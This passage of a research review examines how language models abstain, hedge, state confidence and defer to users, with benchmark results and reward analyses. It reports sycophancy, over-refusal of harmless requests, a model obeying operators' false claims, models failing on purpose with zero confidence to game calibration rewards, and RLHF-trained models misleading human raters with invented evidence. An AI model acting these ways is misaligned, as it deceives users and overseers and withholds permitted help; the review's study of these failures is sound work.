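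A larger obstacle is that most requests have no answer key. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because a program often misjudged other kinds of answers. A request for advice or a summary can have many good responses, each partly right. A developer could use another model as the judge, but Che and colleagues calculate that sometimes crediting vague wording would weaken the incentive to report confidence honestly. They limit their claims to answers that a program can check.

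People weren't asked to rate the answers or act on them in any of these studies, so the results don't show whether a percentage after every reply would help or annoy users. The rewards also give little credit for the hedges most useful in conversation. For HotpotQA, the answer had to match the stored one exactly. If a model trained this way were asked for the birthday, "some time in autumn" would count as wrong, just like "3 July".

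## Measurements of released models: abstention, hedging and deference

Most of the training experiments used small open models and changed one thing at a time. The assistants people use every day are much larger, and their developers combine several training methods and publish few details about them. Tests of these released models measure the behavior users see but rarely show which part of the training caused it.

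### Similar accuracy with very different error rates

Abstention can change a lot while accuracy stays almost the same. In the SimpleQA comparison that Kalai and colleagues published, OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini. It gave 2 fewer right answers per 100 questions, but 49 fewer wrong ones. A user would be better off with o4-mini only if a right answer did nearly 25 times as much good as a wrong one did harm.

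The newer model seems to be much better than o4-mini at choosing which questions to answer. Indiscriminate caution can't explain the difference, because if o4-mini had skipped questions at random until it answered only 48 per cent of them, as the newer model did, it would have got about 12 per cent right and 36 per cent wrong. Greater knowledge probably doesn't explain it either, since in the later *Nature* experiment the closely related GPT-5-mini and o4-mini got almost the same share of SimpleQA right when told to guess. But more than half of the newer model's answers were wrong, so with a penalty of 1 for errors it would still score below a program that always abstains.

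Reasoning at length before answering doesn't explain the change. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, published when the test was released, reports that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. It suggests that they may use their reasoning to recognise when they don't know an answer. Yet o4-mini, also a reasoning model, abstained on only 1 per cent of questions.

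SimpleQA has no separate category for hedged answers, so these figures measure abstention well and hedging not at all.

### An independent index and the system cards of 2026

The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises confident wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of replies that were wrong answers rather than abstentions, out of all replies that were not correct. On SimpleQA, the same calculation gives 99 per cent for o4-mini and 33 per cent for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

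The newsletter writer Karo Zieminski reported the rates of three leading models in spring 2026: 36 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 50 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 86 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy of any model on the test at the time, 57 per cent, so it answered about 37 per cent of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6 per cent. As Zieminski points out, its 86 per cent rate is not the share of its answers that were wrong.

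If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, GPT-5.5 scores a net 20 points per 100 questions. Opus 4.7 has a lower hallucination rate, so it would score higher if it got more than about 41 per cent of the questions right. Ranking models by either accuracy or hallucination rate alone can therefore mislead someone choosing between them.

Over-abstention also lowers the hallucination rate, because each "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered adds to the replies that were not right without adding a wrong answer. Knowledge can make abstaining harder. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know", but a model that knows some has to estimate its confidence. A knowledgeable model may thus have a high hallucination rate partly because it has incomplete knowledge of many of the questions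 it gets wrong.

Developers also report their own tests in system cards, the documents they release with major models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, includes results from a deliberately hard test in 12 languages. The questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. Mythos Preview answered 12.1 per cent wrongly and replied "unsure" to 55.2 per cent, which leaves about 33 per cent right. The table compares this result with the others. The percentages in its last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

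| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 12 languages | 33% | 12% | 55% | 73% | 18% |

Only the two SimpleQA rows can be compared directly, because the tests differ in difficulty. Counts of abstentions can't establish calibration, though the summary calls Mythos Preview "well-calibrated" based on its result.

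Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, as is usual, and the two models did equally well on the questions they both answered, then slightly more than half of the extra answers were wrong. This move along the accuracy-coverage curve makes little difference to someone playing a quiz, but a user for whom errors have serious consequences would be better off with the older model.

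The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one pre-release test, teams used Mythos 5.2 for demanding research tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It tended to overrate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Yet 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. People can evidently find a model very helpful on work where its confidence is unreliable, though an expert may notice an inflated claim of novelty that a beginner would accept.

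### Refusals of harmless requests

System cards also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It is easy to confuse with over-abstention because both leave the user without an answer. But a model that refuses to explain how a computer virus spreads may be able to explain it correctly, so the refusal doesn't reflect its knowledge.

Anthropic's 2026 results vary by subject. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates in one group of tests on sensitive topics. In that month's card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, it reports that the model refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. Bai and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2022 when they trained a model too much for harmlessness.

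Some refusals don't come from the model itself. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has separate classifiers that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology research. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early use, with about 60 per cent fewer for cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that were removed were probably unnecessary. The change made Fable more helpful to users, but the figures don't measure whether Fable 5.2 is better at saying "I don't know".

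### Leaving decisions to the user

HumanAgencyBench tests deference to the user's decision, along with five other behaviours that its developers think support human agency. Sturgeon and colleagues used it on 25 models from 2024 and 2025, so the results describe assistants that have mostly been replaced by newer ones. They prepared and scored the tests for each behaviour as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, then scored their quality.
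2. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar messages and took one from each group.
3. Each model replied to all 500 messages.
4. OpenAI's o3 started each reply with 10 points and deducted points for the faults on a list. The model's score is its average, as a percentage of the maximum.

To check o3's judgments, the researchers asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies, with about five people per reply. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. O3 agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while one person agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. So o3 matched the group's view better than a typical member did, but people disagreed so much that the group's view is a rough standard. On decisions in particular, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed at 0.93, so the two AI judges applied the rules in much the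 same way, though they could do so even if the rules were wrong.

In the "Defer Important Decisions" tests, which cover life decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. The typical reply expressed hesitation about making the decision but then recommended a course of action.

Scores varied widely between models from the same company, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8 per cent, GPT-4.1 3.5 and GPT-4.1-mini 2.1, a range of 47 points that is wider than the gap between Anthropic's average and xAI's. The ranking of the models hardly changed when three other judges replaced o3, which had judged its own replies and might have favoured them. GPT-4.1 had no advantage from having written the tests.

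Deferring to a user's decision also involves accepting the user's reasons, and the companies rank differently on this. In another set of tests, the user has an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money. Models score high for accepting the priority and low for steering the user towards the conventional benefit. Meta's models averaged 56.2 per cent, xAI's 52.0 and Anthropic's 25.1, the lowest of any company. Anthropic's models were thus the most likely both to leave a big decision to the user and to question what the user wanted from it, so a single score for deference could not describe them.

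Scores also rose on some measures and fell on others from one generation of models to the next. The most recent models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic scored 62 to 81 per cent on asking clarifying questions, far above most earlier models, 12 of which scored below 10. But on "Maintain Social Boundaries", Anthropic's scores fell from about 90 per cent for the Claude 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 for the Claude 4 models. In these tests, a user asks the model to be, for example, their boyfriend or financial adviser. A model loses points if it agrees, promises something it can't do, such as checking in on the user later, or fails to mention its limits.

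A model that falsely promises to check in on someone fails at epistemic humility, because it is wrong about its own abilities. The rest of the fall is harder to judge. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would approve if an assistant built as a companion agreed to be one, and that views on such relationships may change. They also discourage treating the scores as a leaderboard and warn developers not to optimise for them.

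Some users want a recommendation. A person who asks whether to take a job, and explains that weeks of indecision have made them ill, is asking for a definite answer. If the assistant replies that only they can decide, it may respect their authority while ignoring their request. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores, and note that experts in public policy have defended "nudging" people towards particular choices. They reward deference because, in their view, nobody should rely on a current language model for a life decision after one short exchange.

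That is a good reason for a model not to issue a verdict, but a much weaker reason to withhold an opinion. A friend who said "I'd take the job, mainly because of the pension, but it depends on how you feel about moving" would give the person something to think about and still leave the choice to them, since they have to live with it. The replies typically hesitated and then recommended something, and their average score was 39 per cent. This suggests that replies lose many points on this benchmark for making recommendations, so a more helpful reply can get a lower score.

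### Following the user's opinion

Many tests of sycophancy look for a complete change of answer, so they miss a model that moves from "this is false" to "there may be something in it" because the user seems to believe the claim. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures these smaller shifts in ordinary wording, and is one of the few tests of released models that take hedging into account.

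The researchers took 349 claims about the world, such as one on the effect of daily social media use on teenagers' anxiety, and had two language models write 32 prompts about each. Some prompts imply that the user believes the claim, and others imply that the user doubts it. They removed any prompt that offered new evidence, since a model should change its answer in response to evidence. They collected about 201,000 replies from 18 models. Two AI judges then estimated the probability that each prompt and each reply expressed for the claim, based on the odds its writer would consider fair in a bet.

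For each claim, the researchers fitted this line:

log-odds of the reply = baseline for the claim + slope × log-odds of the prompt

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A model's Pander Score is its average slope multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's apparent belief has no effect on average, and a score of 100 means the model's expressed belief moves as far as the user's.

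Suppose a model rates a claim as 20 per cent likely when the user seems undecided. If the user instead sounds 90 per cent sure that the claim is true, a model with a score of 28 will express about 32 per cent confidence in it, and a model with a score of 70 about 54 per cent. The second model's answer has changed from doubt to mild support without any new information about the subject.

The table gives scores for six of the leading models of August 2026. In the instructional prompts, the user asks for a piece of work that assumes something about the claim. The researchers counted only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly matters, so a request for one-sided debating notes would not qualify.

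| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | +28 | +70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | +16 | +65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | +14 | +34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | +7 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | +5 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | +1 | +19 |

All 18 models deferred more to the user's opinion when given a task than in conversation. Claude Fable 5 deferred least in conversation, where the user's opinion had almost no effect on it, but two other models deferred less when given a task. A model trained to discuss claims honestly doesn't automatically apply the same standard when it writes a report. The difference will matter more as people delegate more work, because they may read a finished document less critically than an answer in conversation.

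Correcting the user doesn't have to make a model less helpful. In one test, the user asked for a sign that included an exaggerated version of a disputed health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated number, while Fable 5 used a number that the research supports. Both signs were usable. Similarly, if a doctor asks for a report recommending that a patient go home because the symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk", an assistant could draft the report and point out the symptom that doesn't fit.

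The rankings are more reliable than the exact scores. The AI judges' estimates correlated with people's at 0.77 for the replies and 0.83 for the prompts, and using a judge from a different company didn't reverse any clear difference between models. However, in conversation every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. Fable 5's score of almost zero is therefore probably an average of a positive score on one set and a negative score on the other, meaning it sometimes leaned away from the user's opinion. The judges also discarded replies that expressed no clear view, so a model wasn't penalized for avoiding a question. All the tests were in English and ended after one reply, so they may understate the influence of users who keep insisting.

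Instructions can also come from the business that deploys a model. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic describes the model as "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. It more often obeys a business's instructions to make claims it knows are false when it judges that they will do little harm. Here the model defers to an operator rather than to a user's opinion, but the result is similar to that under instructional prompts, because the reader receives a false claim without a warning.

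### Tone and judgement

A model could also become less sycophantic by becoming unpleasant. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on both sycophancy and hallucination, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, apparently meaning replies that discourage the user more than they should. Developers need to know whether an assistant can disagree without sounding like this, and whether their tests can distinguish being polite from giving in to the user.

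Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that some popular tests can't distinguish the two. Psychologists use "receptiveness" for a way of talking that shows willingness to consider the other person's view, for instance by acknowledging it, naming points of agreement and hedging one's own claims. If a user likes a poem that the model considers poor, a receptive reply might recognise the poem's appeal and then explain its flaws. Tests of "social sycophancy" treat validation, indirectness and a positive tone as warning signs, so they may penalise that reply even though the model hasn't changed its mind.

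The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where the most popular comment said yes. Among replies that told the poster they were wrong, those with higher social sycophancy scores were also more receptive (correlation 0.64). They then had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the human comments in a more receptive style. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

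In a separate study, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions that reached the same verdict. They rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. People who agreed that the poster was in the wrong liked them even more, so the preference doesn't come from sympathy with the poster. For model-written replies, the gain was only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already much more receptive than the human ones. The raters were judging advice to a stranger, and the study didn't measure whether anyone who received such advice followed it.

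Hedging is part of receptiveness, which creates a problem for epistemic humility. "You might have been a little unfair to your sister" can express real doubt or politely state something the speaker is sure of. The researchers checked that the rewriting kept the verdict, but a reply can keep its verdict and still sound less certain than is warranted. Readers who take every hedge as doubt would then mistake a firm judgement for a tentative one. A developer who wants both tact and calibration would do better to soften the tone with acknowledgement and keep hedges for uncertainty.

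To measure deference, Isley and colleagues gave each model the same conflict twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral account of other people. A score of 0.5 means the model favours the poster equally in both versions. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra all scored between 0.47 and 0.50, although they differed greatly in receptiveness. The older open model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, meaning the poster's wording shifted its verdict in the poster's favour 12 percentage points more often than against. Leading models may therefore avoid taking a user's side in a quarrel but still accept the user's false assumptions in a work task, as the Pander Scores indicate.

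Telling a model to be more receptive made it more deferential. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. This resembles the finding that fine-tuning models on warmer responses made them agree with more false beliefs. But when the researchers had each model write its reply first and then revise only the style, both became much more receptive and their scores stayed between 0.48 and 0.50. Settling the verdict before adjusting the tone seems to protect a model's judgement. The method requires a second pass over each reply, and the researchers tested it only on moral advice.

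### The GPT-4o update and the search for causes

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the new version praised obviously bad ideas. In its later explanation, OpenAI pointed to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that was keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve the launch measured sycophancy.

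This case supports the earlier evidence that people's ratings can reward agreement. OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed between the two versions, but could name only a likely combination of causes. Outside researchers know much less. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that they can't see most of the development choices that might explain their results. The fall in Claude's social boundaries could come from new preference data, revised principles, a decision to make the models friendlier, or a side effect of training for something else.

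The same uncertainty applies to improvements. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5-thinking-mini with a reward for abstaining, better examples of "I don't know", or both, and the SimpleQA results would look the same in each case. Comparing companies is harder still, since their models also differ in size, training text and the amount of reasoning they do before answering.

Some differences don't come from training. Fable and Mythos block different requests although they are the same model. Mythos 5 gave worse replies than before in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the instructions its app sends with every conversation. A researcher testing the model without those instructions would get different results from someone using the app. Small changes to a prompt can also have large effects. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked clarifying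 questions far more often than other models of its time, but almost any addition to the prompt, even a request to act as a helpful assistant, made it ask fewer.

A model's behaviour may also change when it recognises a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicions that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

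Developers could answer many of these questions by running the same tests, with the same prompts and settings, on copies they already have of a model from each stage of its training. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison, but only with models from 2023. For a current assistant, these tests could show at which stage it started to abstain more and how many right answers it stopped giving at the same time.

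## How a humility score can rise without humility

Tests of humility measure outward signs, such as unanswered questions, words of doubt or low stated confidence. A model can learn to produce more of these signs without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know. The simplest example comes from TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions about common misconceptions. A reply counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always says "no comment" gets a perfect score for truthfulness. The test therefore also scores informativeness, on which such a model gets zero.

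With the second score, readers can check how much of a gain in truthfulness comes from uninformative replies. LACIE training doubled Mistral-7B's truthfulness score, but only about a tenth of the trained model's replies were uninformative, so they can explain at most a little more than a third of the gain. Two separate averages can still mislead, though. A model that says "no comment" to half the questions and repeats a misconception in reply to the rest scores 50 per cent on both, even though none of its replies are both true and informative. It is therefore safer to report the share of replies that are both.

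### Counting hedges and errors

Researchers still use hedging words to measure behaviour. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding patterns in a model's behaviour, and one of its five test tasks was to find when a model responds without "hedging" words. This task is a reasonable way to test a search method, but it would be a poor test of humility, because a model could score well by adding "I may be wrong" to every answer. Counting hedging words can also miss doubt that a model expresses by naming two possible answers.

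The same study gives a reason to be careful with claims about when a model hedges. The researchers had language models look for behaviour patterns and judge which ones were real. When the researchers tried to reproduce these patterns with new prompts, they estimated that at least 40 per cent were false on average across the tasks, whichever search strategy the models used. Adding a statistical test cut the rate to around the 10 per cent target, but also discarded about a third of the real patterns. Someone who notices that a model hedges about medicine but not about law should therefore check this on fresh questions before believing it.

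Hedging can also become a way to avoid errors during training. The researchers behind *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a model to write long captions for images and built a safeguard against this into the reward. Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared each caption with a reference caption, checked every difference against the image and listed the errors. A caption that says an object is "possibly" a chair is hard to prove wrong, so the judge's instructions treat a hedge as an error when the image is clear. The researchers also multiply the reward by:

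exp(−c × number of ambiguous phrases above a free quota)

The quota depends on the caption's length, and c sets the size of the penalty. If c were 0.1, five phrases above the quota would reduce the reward by 39 per cent. The quota leaves room for some honest doubt, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether a hedge is warranted. Two equally long captions with ten hedges each get the same reduction, even if one describes a blurred photograph and the other a sharp one.

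A captioning model can also avoid errors by writing less. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, false claims fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. The itemised reward made this trade-off visible. The table shows the results after the researchers gave serious errors more weight, but before they applied the penalty for ambiguous phrases.

| Extra weight for serious errors | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
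|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| Moderate | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| Strong | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Between the first row and the last, the model left out one more fact for every two false claims it avoided. That may be a good tradeoff, but it is a move along the curve, like the one produced by changing an abstention threshold. A developer who tracked only false claims would have thought the model had become better at identifying what is in the picture.

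### Deliberate failure with accurate confidence

A model can also fake stated confidence, though this seems harder than faking phrases. It can answer wrongly on purpose and state 0 per cent confidence, which makes that confidence accurate. One model did this when Damani and colleagues continued its training with the Brier term alone. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the reward includes correctness.

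One family of rewards they study has this form, where c is the stated confidence and correctness is 1 or 0:

correctness − k × (c − correctness)²

RLCR uses k = 1. A developer who cared more about calibration might choose a higher k. If a model has a chance p of being right and states it honestly, its average reward is:

p − kp(1 − p)

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence always earns 0. Failing on purpose therefore earns more than honest effort whenever the expression is negative, which happens when p is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 1, the expression equals p², which is never negative, so honest effort never earns less than failing on purpose. With k = 2, failing on purpose earns more when p is below 50 per cent. The table applies both rewards to the three groups in the example of 100 questions.

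| Chance of being right | Honest effort, k = 1 | Honest effort, k = 2 | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |

With k = 2, failing the 20 hardest questions raises the model's score, and failing the 30 questions it half knows doesn't change it. If the model failed both groups, it would lose 17 of its 62 right answers and still be perfectly calibrated.

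Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with a version of HotpotQA from which they had randomly removed two of each question's source texts. This makes a question harder if the missing texts were relevant. The table shows the accuracy after training with each reward.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% |
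| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding the Brier term with k = 1 barely reduced the number of right answers. With k = 2, the model gave about a sixth fewer right answers to easy questions and less than half as many to hard ones. The formula predicts this pattern for a model that gives up on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. By the end of training, some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

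The k = 2 reward imposes a confidence threshold that nobody stated, although a developer who asks for a confidence figure with every answer usually wants users to choose their own. It also gives "Unknown" and an invented answer the same reward if both come with zero confidence, and a user who overlooks the figure may act on the invented answer. One could still defend the k = 2 model, since "Unknown" is an honest reply and a penalty of 1 for wrong answers would also encourage a model to abstain when its confidence is below 50 per cent.

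The formula shows when a model has an incentive to fail, but training doesn't always make it fail. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy with k = 2 was almost zero at every level of difficulty, compared with 39 to 53 per cent after training for correctness only. On BigMath, another set, accuracy hardly changed, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32 per cent of the time. Che and colleagues' explanation of constant abstention may apply here too. The model's chance of solving most DeepMath problems was probably below the 50 per cent limit, so giving up brought a higher average reward. On BigMath, the model solved 95 per cent of the easy problems and 75 per cent of the medium ones. Tan and colleagues leave to future work the question of exactly when such failures occur.

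Other scoring rules can create a stronger incentive. When the researchers replaced the Brier term with a logarithmic one of weight 1, the limit rose to about 65 per cent, and accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell to 20, 6 and 2 per cent. The logarithmic penalty for confident errors has no upper bound, which may appeal to a developer who worries about such errors, but a correctness reward of 1 is then too small to make hard questions worth attempting. With a much smaller weight on the same rule, accuracy stayed about the same.

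A reward that encourages honest confidence can still encourage deliberate failure if an honest model's average reward falls as its chance of being right rises. With k = 2, the average falls from 0 when the model has no chance of being right to −0.125 when it has a 25 per cent chance, so a model that learned a little about a hard subject would receive less reward than one that learned nothing.

Tan and colleagues also relate these rewards to the penalised tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In this comparison, a model takes many copies of the same test, each with its own stated threshold. If it states a confidence of 70 per cent, it answers on every copy with a threshold below 70 per cent and abstains on the others. Whatever weights a developer gives the copies, the model cannot expect to raise its total score by misstating its confidence or failing deliberately. The k = 1 reward corresponds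 to weights proportional to 1 − t for a threshold t, so the copies that require the least caution count most.

Training can still go badly under a reward that provably gives a model nothing to gain from failing on purpose. One such reward, a mixture of the Brier and logarithmic rules, meets all the conditions but reduced accuracy on DeepMath to between 23 and 33 per cent.

### Confidence that follows consistency

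Training can also improve calibration without teaching a model to notice its errors in general. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a multiple-choice question right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with some topics held out for testing. The researchers read confidence from a probe, a small component attached to the model's internal state, so the results concern what a model can predict about itself, not what it would tell a user. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04. After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on the held-out topics.

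The researchers then compared two quantities to find out what the models had learned to predict. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option, while consistency measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly it favours any one option, right or wrong. If a model gives 97 per cent to a wrong option and 1 per cent to each of the other three, its accuracy is 1 per cent, but its consistency is about 0.88.

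When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and the model was far too confident on many questions it reliably got wrong. The held-out arithmetic questions closely resembled the training questions, while the held-out medical topics were quite different from the others. When models trained on arithmetic were given science or medical questions, their confidence also switched to following consistency.

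Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned how well they usually do on the kinds of questions they were trained on, and that on other questions they relied on how settled their answer was. A calibration test that resembles the training set can therefore give an excellent score that won't hold for other subjects. The models had between about 3 and 14 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger models that reason at length may do better.

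Consistency is still a useful check, because guesses tend to vary, as DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays did. But it fails when a model has firmly learned a falsehood. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the original error in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The numbers are small, but they show that a model can give the same wrong answer every time it is sampled.

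Hedges in ordinary words may not even follow consistency. In 2024, before proposing that hallucinations be defined as confident errors, two of the same researchers had tested how well hedges match a model's internal uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked GPT and Gemini models factual questions and estimated their internal confidence from 20 further answers to each, much as Liu and colleagues did later. A judge model then estimated how certain the wording sounded. The score for an answer is:

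1 − |certainty of the wording − internal confidence|

Needless hedges lower this score as much as missing ones do, so it is much better than a count of hedges. But a model can raise its simple average by declining the questions it is less confident about. Suppose a model always sounds certain and has an internal confidence of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half. Its average score is 0.7. If it declines the second half, its average rises to 0.9, although it still never hedges. To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues grouped the answers by internal confidence and gave each group equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

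Without special instructions, the models did not hedge at all and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When they were asked to express uncertainty, most scores were still below 0.60, and the highest was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure subjects. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and did not hedge others that kept changing. These models are old, but GPT-5 did little better in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

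### More convincing errors and fewer answers

If people judge whether a model's confidence is justified, training can raise the score by making errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward model was trained either on general Chatbot Arena votes or on people's judgements on the same kind of task. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

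The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, with a bonus for correct judgments. The last two columns cover problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
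| Reading, judgements on the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct outputs. Afterward, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including made-up statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

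The reading task was very hard. Readers had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and they were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time even before the model was trained. They would surely catch more errors with more time, but raters often work quickly. After the model was trained on task judgements, the readers' error rate rose to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. Wen and colleagues did not measure hedging, but their experiment shows that a rater's approval of a confident answer can be a poor guide to whether the confidence is warranted.

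A model can also improve its selective accuracy while becoming nearly useless. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length but not correctness. On 320 test questions, the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent, while selective accuracy, measured only on the questions it answered, rose from 55.6 to 65.7 per cent. The number of correct answers fell from 160 to 23, but someone who looked only at selective accuracy might have thought the model had learned when to stay silent.

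This is weak evidence that a model will learn to avoid committing to an answer. Sahoo and Shenk cut off each response at 256 tokens and required the answer at the end. The reward favoured longer text, so most responses probably hit the limit before reaching the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned reluctance to answer, and suggest retesting the model with a higher limit. The gain in accuracy is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test during training, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54 to 20 per cent, though only five questions had an answer by then.

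### Tests that are harder to game

Paired questions prevent a model from raising its score by being cautious about everything. A tester can ask for the birthdays of a famous singer and of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, repeat this with many such pairs, and subtract the abstention rate on known questions from the rate on unknown ones. A model that always abstains or always answers scores 0, while one that abstains on 90 per cent of the unknown questions and 20 per cent of the known ones scores 70. But a model may learn to abstain when it sees an unfamiliar name, which is easier than noticing that it lacks a fact about a familiar person. Pairs about the same person, such as Kalai's field of research and his birthday, would be a stricter test. They would still leave out the facts that a model gets right half the time, where hedging is most useful.

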